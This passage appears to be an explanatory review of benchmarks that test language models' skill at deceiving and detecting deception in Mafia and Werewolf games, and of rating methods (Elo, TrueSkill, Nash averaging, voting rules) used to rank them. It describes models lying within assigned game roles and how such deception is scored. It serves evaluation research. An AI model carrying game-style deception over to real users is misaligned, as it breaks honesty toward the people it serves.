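With ten models there are 10³ = 1,000 ways to fill the three roles, but only 3 × 10 = 30 numbers to estimate. With 100 models there would be a million line-ups and 300 numbers. If the formula holds, most line-ups do not need to be played.

Costa and Vicente ran 100 games for each of 140 line-ups. They then used Bayesian inference, with a weak prior on each score, to estimate the deceiving, disclosing and detecting scores that best account for the mafia's wins.

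In the published win counts, with Grok 3 Mini as both mafioso and villager, the town won 97 of 100 games when Claude Opus 4.1 was the detective, but only 28 when Llama 3.1 8B was. With Mistral 7B as mafioso and villager, the same change of detective lowered the town's wins from 66 to 26. On the logit scale, the town's win rate fell by 4.4 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The detectives are the same in both cases, so the formula attributes the difference to the villagers and makes Grok's *v* about 2.6 times Mistral's.

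The scores have no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every *m* and *d* leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every *m* and *d* while halving every *v*. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average *m* to 0 and the average *v* to 1, so a score describes a model only relative to the other nine.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente held back 28 of the 140 line-ups, estimated the 30 numbers from the other 112, and predicted the missing win rates. They repeated this until they had held back each line-up once. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and result. For example, predicting 30% where the mafia won 40% gives a squared gap of 0.01. The formula scored 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the baseline of 0.0312.

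The paper describes the baseline as always guessing 50%, which seems to be a mistake that understates the result. Based on the published counts, always guessing 50% scores about 0.052, while always guessing the mafia's average win rate scores about 0.031. The formula therefore probably removed three quarters of the error of the average-win-rate baseline, which is the harder one to beat. Its score of 0.0073 means its predictions typically missed by eight or nine percentage points. Even perfect predictions would score about 0.002, because 100 games give only a rough estimate of a win rate.

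This is a good result for 30 numbers, but it covers a narrow set of line-ups. In all 140, one model fills at least two of the roles, so none of the 720 line-ups with three different models is included. Costa and Vicente say that the test doesn't verify the formula for line-ups they didn't play. A villager might favor a speaker that writes as it does, though Grok showed no sign of this. When Grok was both mafioso and villager and DeepSeek was the detective, the town won 98 of 100 games.

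The reduction also doesn't show that multiplying by *v* is right, since the only comparison is with a constant guess. An obvious alternative is logit(*p*) = *m* − *d* − *v*, which also uses three numbers per model and in which a better villager always lowers the mafia's chances. This alternative can't explain why changing the detective mattered so much more for Grok than for Mistral, but the published formula has other problems.

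When Mistral played both mafioso and detective, the town won an average of 48% of games with the nine villagers other than Grok, so the two speakers were about evenly matched, with perhaps a slight edge for the mafioso. By the formula, Grok should have won about half its games or fewer as the villager, but it won 70 of 100.

The games with Llama as the detective support the same conclusion. The mafia won 74 of 100 games with Mistral as both mafioso and villager. Grok did better than Mistral as a mafioso against all five towns they both faced, and it has a much higher *v*. The mafia should therefore have won at least 94 of 100 games with Grok in both roles, but they won 72.

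Costa and Vicente report that the formula's largest errors come where it predicts a high chance of a mafia win, and they attribute this to the higher-order terms they left out. A simpler explanation is that Grok can tell some lies from the truth, regardless of who argues better. The formula would need a fourth number for each model to include this ability. Adding it would probably change the rankings little, because the detective was usually the stronger speaker (the town won 65% of all games), and in such games sensitivity and detection both lead to the right vote.

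### The first version's backgrounds

In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Costa and Vicente stated that some unknown function should connect the three skills to the win rate, and left finding it for later. They instead scored each skill against fixed "backgrounds". To test deception, for instance, one model plays both detective and villager while all ten models take turns as the mafioso. The five background models were DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Mistral 7B. Because of this design, two roles always share a model in the later analysis.

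Within each background, they calculated how many standard deviations a model's win rate was above or below the average of the ten models. They averaged this over the five backgrounds and took the exponential, so a score of 1 is average. Grok 3 Mini scored 6.70 ± 1.16 for detection, DeepSeek 2.13 ± 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.48 ± 0.10. The exponential exaggerates the gaps between the top models. Grok's score is about three times DeepSeek's, but the two models won 84% and 71% of their games as villagers.

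A background score is easy to trace to actual games and doesn't depend on a theory of how the skills combine. But it can't predict the results of a new line-up, and it gives every background equal weight. With a Grok town, for example, the mafia never won more than 20 games in 100, so small differences between mafiosi with win rates near zero count as much as large differences in other backgrounds. The May 2026 version keeps the method as a check and reports that the two sets of rankings agree closely.

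### What the models were good at

Both versions use the same win counts. The table averages these counts over the five backgrounds, so each figure comes from 500 games and has a standard error of about two percentage points.

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as detective | Wins as villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 73% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
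| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 23% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 71% | 54% |

Grok's lead as a villager is real, but most of the other first and last places are less certain. GPT-5 Mini is the strongest discloser in the May 2026 version, but here it is only two points ahead of Opus 4.1 and one ahead of Grok. Sonnet 4 is the weakest detector in both versions, though its place below Llama and Mistral could easily be due to chance.

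Sonnet 4 did poorly as a villager although it did well in the other two roles, a difference that needs explaining. Both versions report that it voted for the mafioso 50.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Grok.

One of the printed games suggests a possible cause. The detective, Diana, named the mafioso at once. Sonnet 4 questioned her, noted that the accused player had become defensive, and wrote "I'm leaning toward believing Diana," but then voted to arrest her. The model had apparently reached the right conclusion and failed to act on it, though Costa and Vicente treat this as a failure to detect deception. It may have named the player it trusted instead of the one it meant to arrest. If it often did this, its low score reflects how it understood the voting prompt more than how it judges liars. The prompt allows players to add their reasons after a vote, so the game logs may show why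 it voted this way.

Disclosure also depends on whether the detective speaks up. In the May 2026 version, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games as the detective, while Llama never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. This difference explains much of the gap between them, regardless of how persuasive they are. Waiting is also risky. In a longer eight-round game, a DeepSeek detective withheld its accusation until the other players had challenged it, and they then found the timing suspicious.

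As mafiosi, nearly all the models defended themselves by accusing the detective in return, so any difference lay in how well they did it. Some wins had little to do with skill. In one game the villager wrongly voted against the detective, but the mafioso, played by Mistral, wasted its vote on the villager. That made a three-way tie, and the mafioso was arrested on a random tie-break.

### Names, speaking order and prompts

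The program assigns names at random, so Costa and Vicente could check whether a name affects a player's chances of winning. In the first version, players called Bob won 55.96% of their games and players called Diana won 53.76%, a gap of 2.20 ± 0.68 points. All the names have win rates above 50% because two of the three survivors are on the town's side, which usually wins. The gap between Bob and Diana is probably real, though it is the largest of six comparisons between four names. The first version also reports a mild advantage for male names, 55.06% to 54.66%, but each figure has a margin of error of 0.34 points, so the difference is not evidence of gender bias.

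Speaking order matters much more. According to the same version, the mafia won 41% of games in which the mafioso spoke last and 28% of those in which the detective did. This 13-point gap is as large as the one between Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini as mafiosi. Whether the villager spoke last made almost no difference. Random ordering keeps this effect from favoring any one model, but in a tournament with a fixed order or few games, an advantage from speaking last could easily be mistaken for skill at lying.

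The prompt has a large effect too. In a revised version, Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, and in another test also extended the discussion to eight rounds. Deception scores under the new conditions correlated with the originals at only 0.5 ± 0.2. Among ten models, that leaves room for many to change places, although one caption calls the rankings "highly consistent". A model's *m* therefore depends partly on the prompt, much as a Concordia agent's score depended on its scaffold.

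### Scoring each statement

Mini-Mafia infers deception from who wins, while Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, measure it statement by statement. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether they had left something out, distorted the facts, changed the subject or made something up. The other players recorded whether they thought the statement was deceptive and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

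Each player's running suspicion of another is then

new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion

If a player's suspicion is 0.4 and the next statement scores 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.75. If the statement after that is harmless and scores 0.2, suspicion falls by just over half, to 0.365.

This method could reveal things that a win rate cannot, such as a lie that everyone saw through in a game the liar still won. Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, and the other players' judgments were right 52% of the time. Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% during a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%.

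The detailed results don't support these figures well. The paper's abstract gives a total of 7,320 statements (the conference page for *WOLF* gives 7,230), but the breakdown by role covers only 324. There, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, or 76% rather than 31%. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, or 71%. A model that has to decide whether it left anything out will usually find something, so the label doesn't separate lying from ordinary caution.

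The labels also make the detection figures look better than they are. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker had labelled it deceptive about 72% of the time. But speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right about 70% of the time, almost matching the 72% and far exceeding the players' overall accuracy of 52%. The suspicion scores distinguished deceptive statements from honest ones at only 0.55 to 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues also write that omissions escape detection more easily than fabrications, but in their table players flagged omissions more often, 57.5% to 40.1%.

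A vote in Mini-Mafia is at least factually right or wrong, which makes it a more trustworthy measure for now, even though it reveals less about any particular lie. *AmongUs-X*, a benchmark by Mirakhor (2026), may combine the advantages of both. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points in a game, and the benchmark compares these reports with the true roles to separate real deception from winning by other means. It covers 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games.

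Better detection doesn't guarantee better results, either. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* tested nine models in a four-player game where three agents share a secret word and the fourth, the impostor, has a related one. Across 90,720 games, models that were better at spotting the impostor tended to do better overall (a correlation of about 0.61), but with so few models this could be chance (*p* = 0.17).

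Mini-Mafia does not measure whether a model is willing to lie. The program assigns the mafioso's role, and the prompt lists deception among the ways to win, so a high *m* only means that a model lies well when the game calls for it. A model that is reluctant to lie and one that lies badly could have the same *m*. *LieCraft*, by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, measures willingness to deceive separately from success at it.

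## How match results become a ranking

Costa and Vicente gave each model three numbers, one for each role in Mini-Mafia. Most tournaments reduce hundreds of wins and losses to a single published rating per model. Rating methods do this differently, and in the Concordia contest the choice of method changed one agent's rank by eleven places.

### Elo

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess. Every player has a rating *r*, and the predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

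*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. After a match, each player's rating changes by

*K* × (result − *p*)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. An unexpected result therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 430 points. The formula gives Astra a 92% chance of winning, the same figure Patel gives, since 10^(−430/400) is about 0.084 and 1/1.084 is about 0.92. With *K* = 32, Astra would gain only 2.5 points for beating Opus 4.6 and lose 29.5 for losing to it. If Astra wins 92% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out and the gap stays the same. The 92% is a prediction from the ratings, and Patel doesn't say how many of the 386 games were between these two models.

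Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two models, A and B, start level and win five games each, with *K* = 32. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A ends up about 50 points behind. In the reverse order, A ends up about 50 points ahead. This is reasonable for human players, because recent games better reflect their current form. But if a language model doesn't change during the tournament, its recent games are no more informative than its earlier ones, and the difference of about 100 points comes only from the order of the matches.

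### Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength *s* and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

If *s* is 10^(*r*/400), this is Elo's formula, so Elo and Bradley–Terry make the same assumption about skill. But a Bradley–Terry ranking, such as Clocktower Radio's, fits all the matches at once, so their order doesn't matter. In the best fit, every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle at the same point if the players keep meeting and the updates are averaged over many matches.

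The method fails when a model has won every game, because no finite rating predicts a 100% win rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's perfect record as mafia on Guzus's site would give it an infinite rating on that side, however few games it had played. Bayesian methods avoid this by starting with a guess about each player's skill and updating it with the results.

TrueSkill is the best known of these. It describes a player's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. In *MINDGAMES*, every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, so its skill could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 41. A surprising result moves μ further than an expected one, and μ moves most while σ is still large. TextArena, the platform on which the arena runs, also keeps a separate rating for each game, since an agent that is good at Mafia may be poor at Codenames. (*MINDGAMES* lists the Concordia contest as another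 user of TrueSkill, but Smith and colleagues report Elo ratings.)

TrueSkill can handle teams and matches with different numbers of players, which Elo can't do directly. Its standard form treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills. This assumption is doubtful for Mafia, where one careless player, like Mythomax on Guzus's site, can expose a skilled partner.

### Games with many players

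When every player competes alone, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to the whole table. Player *i* wins with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

To predict a complete finishing order, the model removes the winner and applies the same formula to the remaining players. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 3/6 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

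*On rankings in multiplayer games* (2026) points out that this model describes games such as races, which put all the players in order. Mafia only divides players into a winning and a losing team. The game in *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) fits the model better. Seven language models talk and vote one another out until the eliminated players choose a single winner. Murphy uses a Bayesian version of Plackett–Luce that takes only the winner of each game into account. This discards some information, since finishing second counts no more than being eliminated first.

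Plackett–Luce assumes that the other players don't affect two rivals' relative chances. Under this assumption, if A is twice as likely to win as B at one table, A is twice as likely to win at every table they share. The assumption can easily fail in a game of alliances, because a third player may protect A and vote against B. Murphy acknowledges this problem and found that voters tended to favor finalists from their own provider.

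### Where one number fails

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each player wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, which averages 50%, so all three get the same rating. Elo and Bradley–Terry then predict 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. More games won't help, because one rating per player can't represent a cycle of wins.

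Cycles like this occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at match results among the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one built on a network that evaluates positions and the other on a network that suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position version beats move version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
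| Move version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats position version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favorite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, in which each player has two more numbers, *x* and *y*. The prediction then depends on

*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)

instead of the rating difference alone. The term in brackets can favor A over B, B over C and C over A all at once. But it doesn't produce a league table, since in a real cycle there is no best player to put at the top.

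Copies of a player cause a different problem. In the 70% cycle, B can be entered several times under different names. The copies play exactly as B does, win half their games against one another, and meet every other player equally often. With B's rating fixed at 1500, the ratings are as follows.

| Players identical to B | A's rating | C's rating | Predicted chance that A beats C | Actual chance |
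|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 1535 | 1465 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 1582 | 1418 | 72% | 30% |
| 10 | 1609 | 1391 | 78% | 30% |

A's rating rises because the pool now has more of the opponents it beats, and C's falls because the pool has more of the opponents it loses to, although no player's skill has changed. With ten Bs, the ratings make A a strong favorite against C, even though A loses to C 70% of the time.

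Copies of an agent can also distort ratings without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C in only about 63% of games.

If one family of models makes up a large part of the pool, a model can rise in the ranking by playing especially well against that family. This can happen without anyone cheating, since Clocktower Radio lists five models twice, at different levels of reasoning, and most companies release several closely related models a year.

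### The equilibrium rating

Kaggle ranks its Werewolf players by "equilibrium rating". Kelly doesn't give the formula, but Google DeepMind researchers had already published a method that rates models at an equilibrium, and Kaggle's may be similar. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat evaluation as a game. In a simplified version, each of two players chooses a model to send into a match and wants it to win.

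In the 70% cycle, a player who always sent A would soon meet C every time. The only safe plan is to send each model a third of the time, and when both players do so, neither can gain by changing. Such a pair of plans is an equilibrium. A model's rating is what a player would gain by switching to that model while the opponent stuck to the equilibrium plan:

rating of *i* = (win rate of *i* against the equilibrium mix) − (win rate at the equilibrium)

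A, B and C all get 0, the highest possible rating. A fourth model that won 10% of its games against each of them would get 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If nine more copies of B enter, the safe plan divides B's one-third share among the ten copies, and no rating changes. Adding copies of the fourth model doesn't change the ratings either, because the plan never sends it. Elo instead measures a model against the average opponent in the pool, so its ratings depend on which models enter.

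Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the first version for machine learning and called it Nash averaging. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that it generalises a much older voting method, maximal lotteries, and that later extensions to several players don't guarantee protection against copies. One reason is that a game with several players can have many equilibria, and the usual rule picks the one with the most even mix of options. If a player has options A and B plus eight copies of B, the most even mix puts 90% of the weight on B and its copies. Liu and colleagues therefore measure evenness in a way that counts identical options as one.

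The drawback of equilibrium ratings is that they can ignore much of the evidence. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put weight on only four of the games and left four programs tied for first. When they added human scores and a program that moved at random, the equilibrium again put weight on four games, but only one of them was from the original four. In another test, Nash averaging ranked language models mostly by the one task out of eight in which GPT-4 had not come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

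This kind of rating is useful in Werewolf for identifying which model would be hardest to counter if opponents could choose any model. It doesn't measure how often a model would win against the opponents it is likely to meet.

### Elections in which scenarios vote

Ranking agents is harder in a contest like Concordia because they earn different kinds of payoff in different scenarios. Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each scenario as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents from highest score to lowest, then combining the ballots with a voting rule. This avoids having to rescale the payoffs, but it ignores the size of each win. With two agents, for example, one that narrowly wins eight scenarios beats one that wins the other six by a wide margin.

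Suppose nine scenarios rank three agents like this:

| Number of scenarios | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle, with margins of 5, 3 and 1.

Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every opponent it beats and half a point for every tie. Here each agent beats one other, so all three tie with one point. The method is simple, but adding a copy of an agent can change the ranking. If a copy of B enters, A beats two opponents instead of one and wins outright.

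Ranked Pairs considers the results with the largest margins first. It accepts A over B (margin 5), then B over C (margin 3), and rejects C over A (margin 1) because that would create a cycle. The ranking is therefore A, B, C. The method resolves a cycle by overruling its narrowest result. Adding copies of an agent can't change the winner.

Maximal lotteries treat the margins as payoffs in a game like the one behind the equilibrium rating. In a cycle of three, each agent's share of the safe mix is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 5/9. All three count as joint winners, with C ahead because it is the only agent that beats A. The iterative version removes the winners and repeats this with the remaining agents until every agent has a place. An agent that wins a round alone gets a whole-number score, while agents that win a round together get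 decimals that show their shares.

Given the same nine ballots as pairwise results, Elo would rate A about 79 points above B and C, which tie. So the same ballots can give A first place, a three-way tie or a joint win with C in front. If one agent beats every other head to head, all three voting rules put it first, but Elo may not. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five events in which C beats both A and B by 3 votes to 2, while A beats B by 4 to 1. Elo ties A with C because each has six pairwise wins.

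Voting rules can also predict results better than Elo, at least in one large test. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 human games of seven-player Diplomacy, ranked the players from most of the games, and used the ranking to predict the finishing order in the rest. Over 50 random splits, Copeland made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, did significantly worse.

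### The Concordia entries re-ranked

Smith and colleagues published rankings of the 26 agents, including the rational agent, under several of these methods. The table shows some of the places, with ties marked by an equals sign. For the last column, they skipped the usual averaging and treated every run of a scenario as a separate election.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries (iterative) | Copeland | Ranked Pairs, as published | Without aggregation |
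|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 | 14= | 14 | 17 |

The agent in the top row went on to win the contest among the final six. Before that round, it ranked anywhere from joint second to thirteenth, depending on the method. Maximal lotteries placed it fourth with a score of 17.25, behind super_agent's 17.43 and xaurish_v2v_agent's 17.31. The decimal parts of these three scores add up to one, apart from rounding. The three agents jointly won the method's second round, right behind MegaMind, so the method doesn't clearly rank any of them above the others.

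The Ranked Pairs column is probably mislabelled. MegaMind's Copeland score was 25 out of 25, which means it beat every other agent, so Ranked Pairs would have to place it first alone. The published column instead has it tied with super_agent on 23 points. The column's scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents. Copeland scores always add up to the number of pairs, because each pair splits one point, but Ranked Pairs scores need not. The column therefore looks like a second Copeland count from different ballots. Those may be the ballots of individual runs, because the same six agents lead both this column and the last column.

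If so, the winner dropped from second to eighth because runs were counted instead of scenario averages, not because of the voting rule. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 in three runs of a scenario, and another scores 0.5 every time. The first has the higher average (0.57) but loses two of the three runs. The eventual winner may have been like the first agent, with some very good runs and many ordinary ones. Whether that makes it a better cooperator depends on whether an occasional large gain is worth more than a steady small one, which is not something a voting rule can determine.

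Some agents ranked about the same under every method. MegaMind came first or second in every table, Yun's agent fifth or sixth, and the rational agent between 14th and 17th. J7_se7en and SFC_test36 never ranked above 24th. Smith and colleagues write that the top three agents were the same across all ranking methods, but this is true only of the final six. In the full field, the methods put roughly the same agents near the top, but in different orders.

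They also describe fluffyagent_v16 as the sole winner in the last column, where it scores 9.33 and four other agents score between 9.11 and 9.22. But the decimals of these five scores again add up to about one, so the five agents share first place.

### How many games are enough

Suppose a model wins 7 of 10 games against another. Its observed win rate is 0.7, but its true win rate could be quite different. One good method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of

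(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed win rate, *n* is the number of games and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the middle of the range is 0.64 and the margin is 0.25, so the true win rate is plausibly anywhere from 40% to 89%. The model could be slightly weaker than its opponent or far stronger. Two equal models would produce a result at least this good for the first of them 17% of the time.

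| Result | 95% range for the win rate | Same range in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | −73 to +367 |
| 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% | +15 to +279 |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | +43 to +251 |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | +73 to +221 |

Foaster's models played ten games per pair, as in the first row. Clocktower Radio's 1,560 games between 27 models average only about 4.4 per pair. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that the chess leaderboard on Kaggle's Game Arena is based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Mini-Mafia used 100 games for each line-up.

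Ratings make better use of few games than these intervals suggest, because they combine a model's results against all its opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is rated above C even if the two have never met. Models on Clocktower Radio had played an average of about 116 games. For a model that wins about half its games against opponents of known strength, the 95% margin after *n* games is roughly 680/√*n* Elo points. That gives ±63 points for 116 games, which is broadly in line with the site's published margins of ±57 to ±93. But combining results this way assumes that skill has no cycles, such as C usually beating A, and a tournament with four games per pair is too small to check that.

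Halving the margin takes four times as many games. A margin of ±20 points requires about 1,160 games per model, which would cost about $60,000 at Patel's average of roughly $52 a game. Rankings based on human votes can be far more precise because votes cost so little. In an example published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a Bradley–Terry program for comparing chatbots, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1079 with bounds of 1073 and 1086.

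Murphy's table ranks models that played very different numbers of games. GPT-5.2 Pro won 2 of 5 games and has an estimated strength of 1.82, with a 95% range of 0.37 to 4.67. Claude Opus 4.6 won 56 of 270 and has almost the same estimate, 1.88, but a narrower range of 1.25 to 2.78. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played and still ranks 20th of 49 models, one place above a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that won 28 of 281, because the method starts every model at a strength of 1 and a single loss in a seven-player game barely changes that. GPT-5.4 Pro's range of 0.02 to 3.35 is too wide for its rank to mean anything, but a reader who looks only at the order would miss this.

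*MINDGAMES* addresses this problem by requiring each agent to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each other game in the final stage, counted across all opponents. This removes the worst cases, but by the rule of thumb above, the margin is still about ±96 points after 50 games and ±124 after 30.

### Role balance

Playing more games doesn't correct a schedule that puts one model on the stronger team more often. On Clocktower Radio, the good team won 60% of the time. If two equal models met and one was always on the good team, it would win 60% of the games and appear about 70 points stronger. If it were on the good team in 8 games out of 10, it would still appear about 42 points stronger.

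A role-balanced match removes this advantage by having each pair of models play again with sides swapped, as in Clocktower Radio's mirrored games. Two equally strong models then each win 60% of their games on one side and 40% on the other.

When the schedule isn't balanced, the rating model can include a term for the side, as chess statisticians do for the advantage of playing white. This works if the advantage is the same for everyone, but in Mafia it probably depends on who is playing. A strong town team may use its detective well, while a weak one may get it killed on the first night.

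Separate ratings for the two sides, like Foaster's, are more informative than one balanced rating. But they need about twice as many games for the same precision, because only half of each model's games count towards each rating.

### Why ratings from different pools don't compare

GPT-5's rating of 1492 in Foaster's tournament and Claude Opus 4.6's rating of 1617 on Clocktower Radio don't show which model is the better player. Only differences between ratings within a tournament affect predictions, so the organisers could add 500 points to every rating without changing any prediction. When the average is fixed, as in the Concordia contest, a rating also depends on how strong the other players are.

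Rating gaps can't be compared between tournaments either. If Patel's version of Blood on the Clocktower had an extra rule that decided half the games by coin toss, Astra would beat Opus 4.6 in 92% of the games that depended on play and 50% of the rest, or 71% overall. Its lead would shrink from 430 points to about 156, even though both models were as skilled as before. Games differ in how much luck they involve, and a scaffold that causes random errors has the same effect as the coin toss. A 100-point lead in a game with a lot of luck may therefore reflect a larger difference in skill than a 200-point lead in a game with little.

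Two pools can be compared only if some of the same players play in both, under the same rules and with the same scaffold. *MINDGAMES* provides a frozen reference set of highly ranked entries that made few errors. A new agent plays them on a fixed, role-balanced schedule, so agents tested months apart face the same opponents. Because the set never changes, developers can tune their agents to beat those particular opponents. The set also comes from the division for open models with fewer than nine billion parameters. As agents improve, near-perfect records against these old, small models will become less useful for predicting how the agents would do against one another.

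## Wins that come from other players' errors

Every rating method takes match results as given, but a player can win without playing well if the opponent names a move that doesn't exist, runs out of time or writes something the game's program can't read. Suppose two models play equally well, but one loses 20% of its games to formatting mistakes. It wins half of the rest, or 40% overall, and the other model wins 60%. The resulting gap of about 70 Elo points on a leaderboard looks like a difference in social skill.

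The best evidence on how often agents win through other players' errors comes from the MindGames Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* says the organisers wanted to test whether agents can model beliefs, detect deception, coordinate under uncertainty and plan ahead. The organisers' paper, *MINDGAMES*, concludes that one of the four rankings mostly measured something other than these abilities.

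### Four games on one platform

The competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams. Agents received text and replied in text, an ordinary program enforced the rules, and TrueSkill turned the results into ratings. There were four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 20 troops among three battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The larger force wins a battlefield, and the player with more battlefields wins the round.
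- In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players chat before each of five rounds, then choose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two.
- In Codenames, two teams of two look at a board of 25 words. One partner knows which words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue, which may not contain any word on the board. The other partner guesses.
- In Secret Mafia, two mafia members face a detective, a doctor and two villagers.

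Secret Mafia had a track of its own, and the other three games made up the Generalization track. Each track had an Efficient division for open models with fewer than nine billion parameters and an Unlimited division for everything else. Teams tested and changed their agents on an open ladder from July to early October 2025. The organisers then reset the ratings for a final stage, which produced 4,264 of the 29,571 games they released. (*MINDGAMES* also cites a website called MafiaBench, dated 2024, as a venue for Mafia tournaments, but gives no results from it.)

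### How often games broke down

| Game | After an invalid action | Games with an error, open ladder | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the player loses | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The program substitutes "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then the player is out. The program silently corrects the detective and the doctor | 77.9% | 50.3% |

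The organisers discarded games in which an agent ran out of time, so these figures include no losses from timeouts.

*MINDGAMES* attributes the errors in Secret Mafia to agents losing track of the game, such as doctors who tried to protect dead players. But in its own breakdown, about 80% of the final-stage failures in that game were replies that the program couldn't read. In Codenames, by contrast, every recorded error was a readable clue that broke the rules.

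To see who benefited, the organisers counted the games in which each leading entry made an error and those in which another player did. They also counted how many of these errors were fatal. These are the figures for the Efficient entries that finished first in their track:

| Game | Entry | Games | Its own errors | Others' errors | Others' fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | In2AI | 98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
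| Prisoner's Dilemma | In2AI | 195 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codenames | In2AI | 69 | 4 | 34 | 34 |
| Secret Mafia | RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 |

Secret Mafia is especially sensitive to errors because it has so few players. Two mafia face four town players, and the first night's attack usually leaves three. If one of those three casts an unreadable vote and does the same on the retry, the program removes that player. The mafia then equal the town in number and win without needing to deceive anyone. Broken games ended after fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game.

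Random errors also favor the mafia, since two thirds of the players who might make them are on the town's side. Agents won more often as mafia than in other roles. *MINDGAMES* calls this a strategic advantage of the role, but errors may explain part of it.

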